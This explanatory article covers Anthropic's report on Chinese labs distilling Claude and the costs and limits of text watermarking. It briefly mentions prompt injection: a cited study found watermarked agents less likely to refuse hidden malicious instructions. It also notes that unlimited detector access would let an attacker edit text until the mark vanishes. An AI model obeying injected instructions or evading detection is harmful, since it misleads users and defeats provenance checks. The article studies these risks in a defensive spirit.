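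The September report names seven laboratories. The table summarizes Anthropic's claims about them.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May–July | Made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May–July | Forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and saved answers |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Forwarded selected customers' requests and extracted hidden reasoning |
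| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Extracted reasoning and used Claude to clean it for training |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its users' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought transcripts from data vendors |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Ran a proxy service through a shell company |

These counts are not all comparable, and they don't measure how much text each laboratory trained on. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already extracted. Xiaomi also had Claude judge the quality of answers, a use that a text watermark can't trace.

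Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions, but outsiders can't easily check them. In the same report, it lists web domains and a network address for a group that ran fake dating apps, but gives no such list for the distillation campaigns.

Account records can show that a laboratory collected Claude's answers, but they can't by themselves show that a particular released model learned from them. A watermark test might provide that evidence. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it knows. It may have learned some of Alibaba's plans because Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training infrastructure.

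The campaigns with dates in the table had all ended by July, and Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would carry a watermark. Testing a model for that watermark would therefore not show whether it was trained on text Claude produced during those campaigns.

For later campaigns, the watermark could be most useful when a laboratory buys transcripts, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. The text then comes from the accounts of many unrelated users, so the provider can't find the buyer by looking for one suspicious group of accounts, but the watermark stays in the text when someone resells it. A trace of the watermark in the buyer's model would still not show whether the buyer knew where the transcripts came from.

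Forwarding requests creates a different problem. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its own model's. If a tester had questioned that model, some of the answers might have been Claude's text, with a full-strength watermark. A test that pooled all the answers could mistake the watermark in a few forwarded ones for a faint trace inherited through training.

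The tester can guard against this by also running the ordinary detector on each answer. A long answer that Claude wrote should often give a clear result on its own, whereas the trace in a student model's output usually shows up only over a very large amount of text. The watermark may well be better at detecting forwarded answers than distillation.

### Replies from China

China's commerce ministry rejected similar accusations on September 9, in response to an advisory from several US agencies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a spokesperson who called the claims groundless and without legal basis. They described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Anthropic published its report the next day, according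 to the Chinese news outlet Caixin, so the ministry was not responding to the report's details.

Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June. They quote Tian Feng, former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" in the AI race. Tian also pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees but objects to the fake accounts and the training of competing models without permission. Neither of Tian's points addresses whether the accounts belonged to the laboratories Anthropic named.

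### What marking costs honest users

In the largest comparison, Dathathri and colleagues at Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over nearly 20 million responses. This is good evidence that users don't notice the watermark in ordinary conversation, but ratings are a crude way to find subtle errors because users may not notice them.

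*TextSeal* compared marked and unmarked answers more directly, by having three annotators judge each of 6,000 pairs in five languages without knowing which answer was marked. By majority vote, the marked answer won 643 times, the unmarked one won 620 times, and the other 4,737 pairs were ties. The results rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points overall and in every language except Arabic, which narrowly missed that threshold.

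The same paper reports less reassuring results for code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, accuracy fell with the watermark from 97.0% to 93.3% at one temperature and from 98.2% to 94.5% at another. Each drop amounts to six problems. In the failures that occurred only with the watermark, the model had left out a line that imports a standard Python feature.

Meta's researchers attribute the drop to random variation, because other keys and random seeds produced differences of similar size on a subset of the benchmarks. But a customer of a real service gets only one key. If many answers start with the same few tokens, the key may make the model more likely to omit that line in all of them. A provider could reduce this risk by testing several keys on code before choosing one.

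In the multilingual test, the model used 16% more reasoning tokens per question with the watermark (240) than without it (207). The researchers think this is also random variation, but the number rose in all five languages. Customers often pay for reasoning tokens, so this increase is worth checking too. Anthropic says that its own watermark needs no extra tokens and that internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability.

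The loss of variety between repeated answers is harder for a user to notice, but it could annoy someone who asks for ten story ideas. TextGrain's entropy budget, like TextSeal's second key, limits this effect but weakens the mark.

More worryingly, Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* reports that watermarking can affect AI agents, which use software tools on a user's behalf. In its tests on six models, SynthID-Text changed whether they used tools correctly and made them less likely to refuse malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, an attack called prompt injection. On some models, the watermark changed behaviour more than changing the temperature did. Hale (2026), in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, suggests that this could become a problem for the EU's rules.

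Lasso sells AI security software, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. Some change is also unavoidable, since any new set of random numbers will alter some of a model's choices. Researchers would have to compare many watermark keys with many ordinary random seeds to distinguish a real weakness from chance. If refusals were less common under most keys, the method itself would be flawed, but if only a few keys had this effect, the provider could avoid them.

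John Gruber argues in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Daring Fireball, 2026) that a tool should not give up any clarity or quality to hide clues in text about where it came from. Ratings and benchmarks can't fully answer this objection, because they can show only that any loss is small.

Privacy is a smaller concern with these watermarks than with the account investigations. Claude's mark contains nothing about the user, and OpenAI's detector doesn't reveal prompts or conversations. By contrast, Anthropic's September report describes documents and requests from people who thought they were using Moonshot's or DeepSeek's models. Anthropic says those companies exposed the data by forwarding it, but the example still shows how much an account investigation can reveal about bystanders.

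Many users worry more about being flagged. Axios points out that a press release could carry an AI mark if a press officer uses Claude to tidy up a human draft. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, describes a fear that the watermark will be a "scarlet letter" and argues that this fear comes from misunderstanding how the watermark works. Anthropic says that light proofreading changes too few words to leave much of a signal, but a translation carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote the original.

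The consequences depend on how people use the detector. A university that ran it on every essay would flag some students who hadn't used AI. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* notes that a watermark could become evidence in a dispute over authorship. If the mark was detected correctly, the dispute would be about how much the AI had contributed, which the watermark can't settle.

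Providers have limited access to their detectors partly for this reason. Anthropic offers its detector to organizations such as regulators, news media and independent researchers, and to some businesses that must check their own outputs. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organizations case by case. Li told Fan that another reason to restrict access is that an attacker with unlimited use could keep editing a text until the detector no longer found the mark. A copier could edit training data in the same way.

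The restrictions also keep most people from checking their own writing, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. If an employer accuses a writer of using Claude, the writer may have no way to repeat the test.
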